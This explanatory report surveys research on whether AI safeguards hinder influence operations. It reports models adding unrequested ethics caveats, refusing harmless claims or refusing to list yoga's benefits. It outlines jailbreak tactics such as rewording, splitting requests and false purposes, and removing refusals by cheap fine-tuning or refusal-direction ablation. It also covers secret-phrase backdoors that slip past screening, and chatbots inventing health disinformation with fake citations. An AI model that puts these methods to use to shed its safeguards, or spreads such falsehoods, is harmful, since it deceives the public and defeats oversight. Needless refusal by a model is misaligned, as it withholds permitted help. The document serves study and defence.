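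Refusal was strongest when Anthropic asked a model to run a whole campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the fully trained model refused both test scenarios at the start and completed almost none of the tasks. An operator can still keep the plan private and ask for one post at a time.

### Asking a model to persuade

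Influence operations also use conversation, such as when a fake account argues with people in the replies. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, the tested model converses with a second model that plays a person who rejects a given statement. The 600 statements are split equally among six categories, which range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious violence. An evaluator model records whether the tested model tried to persuade, whether or not it succeeded. The evaluator matched the majority vote of three human raters on 84% of a sample of messages.

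GPT-4o refused every request to help directly with the 100 most harmful acts. When asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried 59 times. Its training had evidently covered helping with a crime much better than advocating one, though its developer's policies prohibited both.

The same researchers tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts to persuade on the most harmful topics, which shows that developers can close this gap. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Pro's rate had risen and fallen sharply from one release to the next. It was also about 90% when the model was set to reason briefly before answering and 25% when it was set to reason at length.

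Conspiracy theories matter more for influence operations than calls for mass murder do, and refusals to promote them improved only slightly. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories, or the idea of removing human control over AI, only 15–20% of the time. Open-weight models are at least as willing. In a small replication in early 2026, Begmuratov found that four of them agreed to argue for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases.

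### Audits of chatbots on false news

The best-known tests in this area measure whether a chatbot repeats a false claim to a person who asks about it, not whether it refuses to write for an influence operation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has run them since 2024. It also supplies data for training and safeguarding AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

In each audit, NewsGuard tests every chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading at the time, using three prompts per claim. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes these as an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. Only the last resembles the tests above, but the headline figure combines all three.

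| NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The first two rows come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the third is the remainder. The title is accurate but omits that correct answers also became more common. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer and started searching the web, where some of what they found was propaganda. Whether this change was for the worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than no answer.

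Rates also varied widely between chatbots. The Decoder reported that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%. Each chatbot received only 30 questions, so those rates represent three and five answers, respectively. By January 2026, the average across 11 chatbots had fallen to about 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

A test that included no requests from malign actors had similar results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. In one, Meta AI attributed a fake report to the French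 magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. But in the same month, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims even after it had published corrections.

Language also matters. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. InfoOps Bench uses only English, so Quelle and colleagues expect it to understate compliance in other languages.

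These audits concern a different way to reach the public, through chatbots that repeat an operation's claims. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that repeated 207 false claims, by NewsGuard's count. If a chatbot passes one of these claims on to a reader, the operator has gained an audience without asking the chatbot for anything. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the reader's question is innocent, but a model that weighs its sources well is less likely to repeat the claim.

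A model that debunks a claim for a curious reader may still promote it for someone running an influence operation, so developers have to train models both to debunk such claims and to refuse to promote them.

### The price of stricter refusal

A model that declined every political request would score 100% for integrity. To find out how much the high-scoring models were doing this, Quelle and colleagues ran the same test with 50 harmless factual claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. They then used 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The table gives the percentage of responses that repeated the claim without weakening it.

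| Model | State-outlet claims | Harmless claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62 | 96 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76 | 99 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Claude's caution also made it less helpful with harmless claims. All three Claude models fell short on almost a third of them, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because much of Haiku's shortfall came from unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Someone who wants a post about the Olympics would find this advice irritating but would still get the post.

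The gap between the first two columns measures judgement better than integrity alone. It is 61 or 62 points for Haiku and Sonnet 5, 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 5 for Ministral 14B. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had left the weekly roster by then, did as well as any, with a gap of 63 points. It helped with 96% of the harmless claims and 34% of the state claims. So a model can be reasonably selective without being wary of politics in general, although no model tested combined Claude's low compliance on state claims with OpenAI's readiness to help with harmless ones.

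Over-refusal is worse when it falls on one side of politics. If an aligned model refuses right-wing personas more often, as the three in DisElect did, it hardly hinders a foreign operator, who can choose another model, but it affects a conservative student who wants help with a post and gives people a reason to distrust the safeguards. Those models are now old. Anthropic reports political neutrality scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to AI Productivity, but a model that gives neutral answers may still refuse one side more often. InfoOps Bench doesn't compare left-wing and right-wing requests, so it can't show whether newer models still have this asymmetry.

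The results in the last column of the table are more troubling. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed on 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of those critical of China. Some of the reluctance is ordinary caution about sensitive subjects, since GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate also fell, by 18 points. But the rates for both DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell three to four times as much. The rate for Z.ai's GLM 5.2, also a Chinese model, barely fell.

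Quelle and colleagues infer that censorship accounts for part of these models' integrity scores, but how large a part is uncertain. The claims in the main test come from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets, which seldom criticise China. Censorship would therefore usually lead a model to refuse these claims only if the model avoided their whole subject, not just criticism of China.

### Alignment as a censor's tool

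These results support an objection that Ball and Hackemann (2026) raise against the whole field in *Position*. The methods that teach a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can teach it equally well to withhold historical facts and political opinions. Whoever chooses the training examples decides what the model will not say, and the methods don't ensure that they choose well.

China is their main example. Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do something similar. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and how Grok's tone changed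 soon afterwards.

They recognise that people disagree about where legitimate moderation ends, so they limit "misuse" to cases that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. They don't want alignment research to stop. They ask for competition between models, better audits of what developers have trained the models to do, public education, and more thought from researchers about who else will use their methods.

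Censors have tools other than alignment, some of them cruder and cheaper. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. Trained refusals are also fairly shallow, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and people can remove them. This allows propagandists to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and Chinese readers to strip out the censorship.

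But alignment, unlike a filter, can slant an answer without leaving a visible gap, so the objection matters when developers decide what models should refuse. Outsiders can check a narrow rule, such as one against false claims about how to vote. A rule against "harmful political narratives" could cover almost anything, and a government could use it to suppress criticism just by changing the list of narratives.

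### From single requests to operations

A benchmark score is an average over requests to one model, but an operator can try again or switch models. For an operator willing to switch, the relevant score is that of the most compliant model that writes well enough. By Musser's cost estimates, a model breaks even when about one in four of its drafts is usable. If a usable draft is one that keeps the claim at full strength, the three Claude models on the July roster fall well below that rate, Kimi K3 is at it, and the other 13 are above it. Several of those 13 are open-weight.

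Repeating a request also helps an operator who doesn't switch models. If a model complies 9% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The real chance would be lower, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again. But an operator needs only one good version to copy, and can also use jailbreaks, which neither DisElect nor InfoOps Bench set out to test.

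The scores don't isolate the effect of alignment either. Quelle and colleagues used the models through an online service, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter the provider had added. The difference matters for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the model doesn't get the provider's filter.

A refusal also prevents less than a whole piece of propaganda. An outlet or official had already published every claim in InfoOps Bench, so the model only adds a new version for social media. That may still be useful to an operator who needs hundreds of versions in fluent English, but it is much less useful to one who can paste in the original headline.

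Quelle and colleagues say that compliance is not the same as harm. They measure how readily a model would serve a state campaign, and make no claim about its effect on anyone's beliefs. In an earlier run, Ministral 8B added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" to one claim. If an account with no followers posted that, it would mislead nobody, but the benchmark would still record a serious failure. The fifty comments about a bus timetable would not appear in the benchmark, because none of them contains a harmful claim on its own.

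## Tests of how well refusals hold against jailbreaks

An operator whose request is refused can reword it, split it up or give it a false purpose. In tests with false health claims and fake news, these methods got past the refusals of most models most of the time, although two chatbots resisted every attempt in one test.

### Why a learned refusal can fail

Developers use examples to teach models to refuse, but no set of examples covers every way of asking for something. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two explanations that other researchers proposed in 2023.

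One reason jailbreaks work is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand language from a vast amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a reworded request without recognising that it should refuse. Splitting a request into parts exploits the same weakness, because no single part resembles the examples the model learned to refuse.

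Jailbreaks can also work because of competing objectives, since developers train the same model to be helpful and to refuse. Stating a false purpose can make the model more likely to help, but the text it writes is just as harmful. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore stated purposes, because most people who say they are teachers or novelists are telling the truth.

Refusals should be weakest on topics with the fewest training examples, and fake news seems to be one of them. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) found that existing safety datasets contain little fake news, and that models defend against it less well than against toxic language or social bias.

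### Chatbots that lie about health

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes system-level instructions, which apply to every conversation and which visitors normally don't see. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues tested whether such instructions could turn ordinary models into sources of health disinformation. They told five models to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions, twice.

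Five chatbots gave 20 answers each, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times. The chatbots claimed, for example, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. They also supplied fake citations from real medical journals, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

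The researchers built a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people without coding experience can share customised versions of ChatGPT. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reported that they also found two public chatbots there that behaved in much the same way.

Twenty answers per model are too few to put much weight on Claude's 40%, but the other four models complied every time. Once an operator gets a model to accept such instructions, the chatbot will mislead every visitor who asks a sincere question, though the operator still has to attract visitors.

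Mostly the same team tested newer models in November 2025, this time through six consumer apps (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). They sent each app 90 requests for disinformation on six topics, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A third were direct, a third involved playing a character, and a third used a fictional setting. Reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

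| App and model | Direct requests | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

Gemini appeared as safe as ChatGPT and Claude when given direct requests, but it produced disinformation in 58 of the 60 cases where the request was reworded. Its refusals therefore depended much more on the phrasing of the request than on the claim.

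Copilot runs on a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, yet the two had very different results. The difference could come from the model version or from the safeguards in the app. The study tested complete products, so it can't separate the two explanations. Copilot had refused every direct request in a 2023 version of the test, so safeguards can get worse.

These results don't show whether a developer could still build a lying chatbot, because the researchers used the apps as ordinary customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives some reason for concern. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to lie. It might count an invented quarrel in a town council as low-harm, though it should not count a false cancer cure that way.

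### Fake news with and without a jailbreak

JailNewsBench covers a wider range of subjects. Kaneko and colleagues took real news articles from 34 regions, in 22 languages, and asked nine models to write false versions. Even in the basic requests, they told the models to invent details and described the intended effect, such as making an Irish rugby team seem close to collapse. In a second set, they also stated explicitly that the task was to write fake news, and in a third they used five kinds of jailbreak.

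The table gives the percentage of requests that produced fluent text and no refusal, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Plain request | Labelled as fake news | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51 | 10 | 75 |
| Claude 4 | 47 | 12 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 13 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 64 | 14 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 | 19 | 86 |

Using the label "fake news" in a request changed GPT-5's compliance far more than jailbreaks did. The model wrote the false article half the time when the request only described the deception, and a tenth of the time when the request also included the label. Jailbreaks added 24 percentage points to the rate for requests without the label, so an operator who left out the words "fake news" would have got the article two-thirds as often as one who used a jailbreak.

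GPT-5 and Claude 4 did surprisingly badly, given that their close successors resisted every health request. The newer models may be better trained, and the consumer apps may have added protection. A notorious medical myth is also easier to recognise as dangerous than a made-up story about a rugby team. The scoring for GPT-5 and Claude 4 was also looser, because a fluent article counted as a success even if the model had toned down the falsehood.

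### How much harder jailbreaks have become

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

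Models have become harder to jailbreak mainly for biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment by companies. More capable models aren't much harder to break. In one public competition, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

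The institute adds that a category of misuse may be easier to defend against when the capability behind it has few harmless uses. Persuasive writing has a great many, so influence operations are probably closer to the ten-minute end of the range, although neither source gives a separate figure for them.

Differences between companies are just as large. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, using 1,500 jailbreaks they assembled mostly from publicly known components. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*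 (2026), finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

These tests covered only weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere, because developers have put the most effort into preventing bioweapons and hacking. That is a reasonable inference about Grok and Gemini, but strong safeguards in these areas don't imply strong safeguards elsewhere. Claude and GPT could be well defended against requests about viruses but poorly defended against requests for propaganda. The health tests are some reassurance, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's own apps also did best in those.

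### What the strongest defences cover

The best-defended models rely heavily on classifiers, filters that use AI to detect particular kinds of misuse. Part of the improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours may therefore have little to do with alignment.

Tests of jailbreak resistance mainly cover weapons and cyber misuse. When Claude Fable 5's new classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on its answers), an older Claude model answers instead, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Neither list includes influence operations. Anthropic may still screen for them in other ways, but not with the safeguards it advertises for its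 models' most dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn conversations about elections, although Opus 5 had done worse in InfoOps Bench. For Mythos 5.1, the company also measured how well a variant without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score was in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. Because the variant had no safeguards, the test doesn't show how hard the safeguarded version would be to jailbreak.

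According to the system card, the model handled harmful requests better with a simpler protection, the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai, its consumer site. Operators who use the programming interface write their own instructions and can omit Anthropic's.

Even in biology, broad classifiers block a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A classifier for persuasive writing would interrupt charities, advertisers, campaign staff and students. It would also lack the same context that the model lacks.

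A narrower classifier, such as one that detects false instructions about how to vote, would be more practical. Classifiers can work very well against a specific, known threat. One that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But new attacks keep appearing. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that works against the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tried it with harmful biology requests, 92–100% of the requests got past the company's classifiers, depending on the model.

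### Whether jailbroken output is worse

A jailbreak may succeed and still produce poor work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by making models refuse maths and biology questions, whose answers are easy to check, and then jailbreaking them. They defined the tax as the share of normal accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

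The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and the jailbroken model answers 60%, the tax is 25%. Some jailbreak methods reduce the model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduce accuracy at all.

As models have improved, jailbreaks have reduced their accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. A short social media post needs little reasoning, so its quality probably suffers less than that of a difficult biology answer, but neither study tested persuasive writing.

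JailNewsBench reports that ungrammatical or incoherent answers rose from 4.4% with plain requests to 8.1% with jailbreaks for GPT-5, and from 7.6% to 13.8% for the small model Llama3-8B. Among the usable articles, AI judges' average harm score fell from 2.9 to 2.6 for GPT-5, stayed at 2.7 for Claude 4 and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5. An operator using GPT-5 will hardly notice the extra unusable drafts.

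### How much jailbreaks matter for influence operations

Jailbreaks probably matter little to most influence operations, because most models in InfoOps Bench complied with more than half of plain requests. Without a jailbreak, all nine models in JailNewsBench also produced usable drafts more often than Musser's break-even rate of one in four, if every fluent answer counts as usable. If a model refuses, the operator can switch to a more compliant or uncensored one.

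A jailbreak can also be a poor choice for a propagandist, who needs a steady supply of text for months rather than the one successful conversation that may be enough for someone who wants a weapon recipe. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model may also attract the provider's attention.

The cost of a jailbreak would rarely prevent misuse. Even a $14,000 jailbreak would add only about a seventh of a cent to each post in a campaign of ten million posts, if it kept working. A small operator could not spread the cost over so many posts, but could copy a method from a public forum if the model was weakly defended.

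Resistance to jailbreaks is more valuable where the task makes the purpose obvious, as with a chatbot instructed to lie about medicine or an AI agent told to run a network of fake accounts. The agent may also lose more of its ability when jailbroken. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks reduced a Claude model's performance on an agentic task by an average of 40%.

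## Experiments that remove safeguards by changing the model

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals permanently, while an operator who relies on a jailbreak has to keep using it, and the provider may block it at any time. Researchers have removed refusals for a few dollars or less, and the altered models kept most of their abilities.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. Alignment training mainly changes when the model uses them, so a model that refuses to write fake comments still has the skills to do so, such as imitating an annoyed commuter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that barely change. Further training can quickly undo this effect.

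In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customisation service, and a small open-weight Llama 2 model directly. They sent both models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received a 5.

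| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful answers | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful answers | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 harmless examples that teach obedience | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| A public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |

The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on, whereas developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

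The last row shows that even ordinary fine-tuning weakened the safeguards, so people can weaken them without bad intentions. Safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently weakened more than the rest. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, though the pretraining text could also be the cause. Fraud and political campaigning are central to the abuse of online platforms.

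A year later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that in each of 13 open-weight models, one pattern in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing the pattern led the models to answer harmful requests, and adding it led one model to decline to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Permanently removing the pattern from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. In one demonstration, Llama 3 wrote a fake exposé claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, which it had refused to write before the change.

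Later research found a more complicated mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each has a different pattern, although all share a common core. Research summarised in *Minionese* (2026) also separates recognising harm from refusing. A jailbroken model may still detect that a request is harmful while answering it. This fits the idea that safeguards are a thin layer, since a model can lose its refusals and still distinguish propaganda from an ordinary request.

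### How much ability the altered models lose

Arditi and colleagues found that removing safeguards barely lowered models' scores on most tests. The largest Llama 3 model they altered scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The same Llama 3 model dropped from 61.8% to 59.5% on that test, which is unlikely to matter to someone using it for propaganda.

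*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one), and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a harm score above 0.74.

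Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but larger size did not seem to protect a model. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93.

Removing safeguards carelessly can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without trying to preserve ability, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. But only one person has to remove the safeguards without this damage, because everyone else can download the resulting model.

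### The supply of uncensored models

Most people who share open-weight models do so on Hugging Face, a public website. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers. Before November 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. Then a programmer released a tool that automates the removal of safeguards, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

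Copies make uncensored models hard to remove. If Hugging Face deletes an original, an average of 2.4 copies remain on other accounts, and some copies are on other sites. One account that published 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies still circulate. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so action against a few accounts would have more effect than pursuing the more than 1,000 original producers, 61% of whom published a single model. Anyone who had already downloaded a model would still have it.

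An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by March 2025, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The number of users is far smaller, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. The average is also misleading because very popular models raise it. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million downloads. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for every audience. The two studies used different search methods and definitions, so their counts do not show whether the number of uncensored models rose or fell.

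It is even less clear what people use these models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking and fraud. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. Influence operations were not a category, although a general-purpose chatbot is enough for an operator to write fake comments. 10a Labs used a single AI model to classify the applications and did not check its accuracy by hand, so the 25% is a rough figure.

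Some models labelled uncensored still refuse some requests. A 2025 analysis by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. If most of those answers are good enough to post, the share of usable drafts is still far above Musser's break-even point of about one in four. An operator does not need a computer that can run these models, because at least one company sells online access to uncensored models, starting at $0.20 per million input tokens.

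### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models seem to be months behind closed ones in general ability. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, and in 2026, Hossain and colleagues put it at "only several months". But both rely on a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months on benchmarks.

A direct comparison also suggests a short lag between closed and open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with o3, a closed model the company had released about four months earlier. After further training in biology, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on a set of external biology tests but did worse on most of OpenAI's own.

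Operators who use their own computers may face a larger gap, because 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models of that size are far weaker than the best open ones at difficult reasoning. This probably matters little for short political posts, since small models did well in Williams and colleagues' tests. The Russian-linked network CopyCop has used altered Llama models in live operations.

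The choice of models has also widened. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored releases and copies in early 2024, and for roughly half of them since spring 2025. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models. If an American company stopped publishing weights, operators would therefore still have plenty of alternatives.

### Fine-tuning through a closed provider

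Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models without releasing the weights. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version that the customer uses through the provider's programming interface. The provider can screen the examples, add its own, test the resulting model and monitor how the customer uses it.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's screening blocked none of their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's separate moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, when told to apply the usage policies, flagged all 100. Much better screening was therefore already possible, and OpenAI, which received the results before publication, may since have introduced it. But GPT-4 and the other tools flagged none of the ten examples that taught obedience, because they contained nothing harmful.

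The other checks helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Tests of the finished model can also miss problems. One model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% of requests containing a secret phrase. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still listed hidden behaviours of this kind as a way to evade screening, along with mixing small amounts of harmful data into harmless data.

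Propaganda would be especially hard to screen for. A file of 500 comments about bus timetables could come from a council that wants to sort public feedback or from a consultancy that wants to imitate it. The screener has no more context than a chatbot that receives a single request. The operator may only need to teach the model how local residents write, without weakening its refusals.

The provider keeps the fine-tuned model on its own computers, so it can still filter the operator's requests and ban accounts.

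### Training models to resist tampering

Developers could try to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, they simulate an attack during training. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measure how harmful it becomes, and adjust the original so that the same attack would be less effective. They repeat this many times, along with ordinary training meant to preserve the model's abilities. Another approach, circuit breaking, disrupts the activations that harmful requests produce, so that the model can't process those requests normally.

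Researchers usually measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once after a small batch of examples. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands of steps or more. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked the models.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models and found that none withstood a full-strength attack. The best-known method, TAR, reduced one model's average harm score after tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences left the Llama models of little use, with knowledge test scores roughly at the level of random guessing, and the attacks still restored most of the harmful behaviour.

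The defences did better when the attack was limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One carefully tuned defence reduced a model's harm score under this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A closed provider could impose limits like these on its fine-tuning service, but nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded a model.

Even a perfect defence against fine-tuning might not help if an attacker could use another method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks that involve no training, such as suppressing the refusal pattern, can get past these defences because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. The paper proposes including refusal suppression in the defensive training, which made both fine-tuning and the attacks without training less successful. However, it concludes that safeguards remain vulnerable unless developers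 remove the knowledge itself.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological weapons by removing related text from their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. To filter the data, they first used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, or 8–9% of the total. In the other, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and put those it classified as harmless back into the training data. Filtering required less than 1% as much computing as training.

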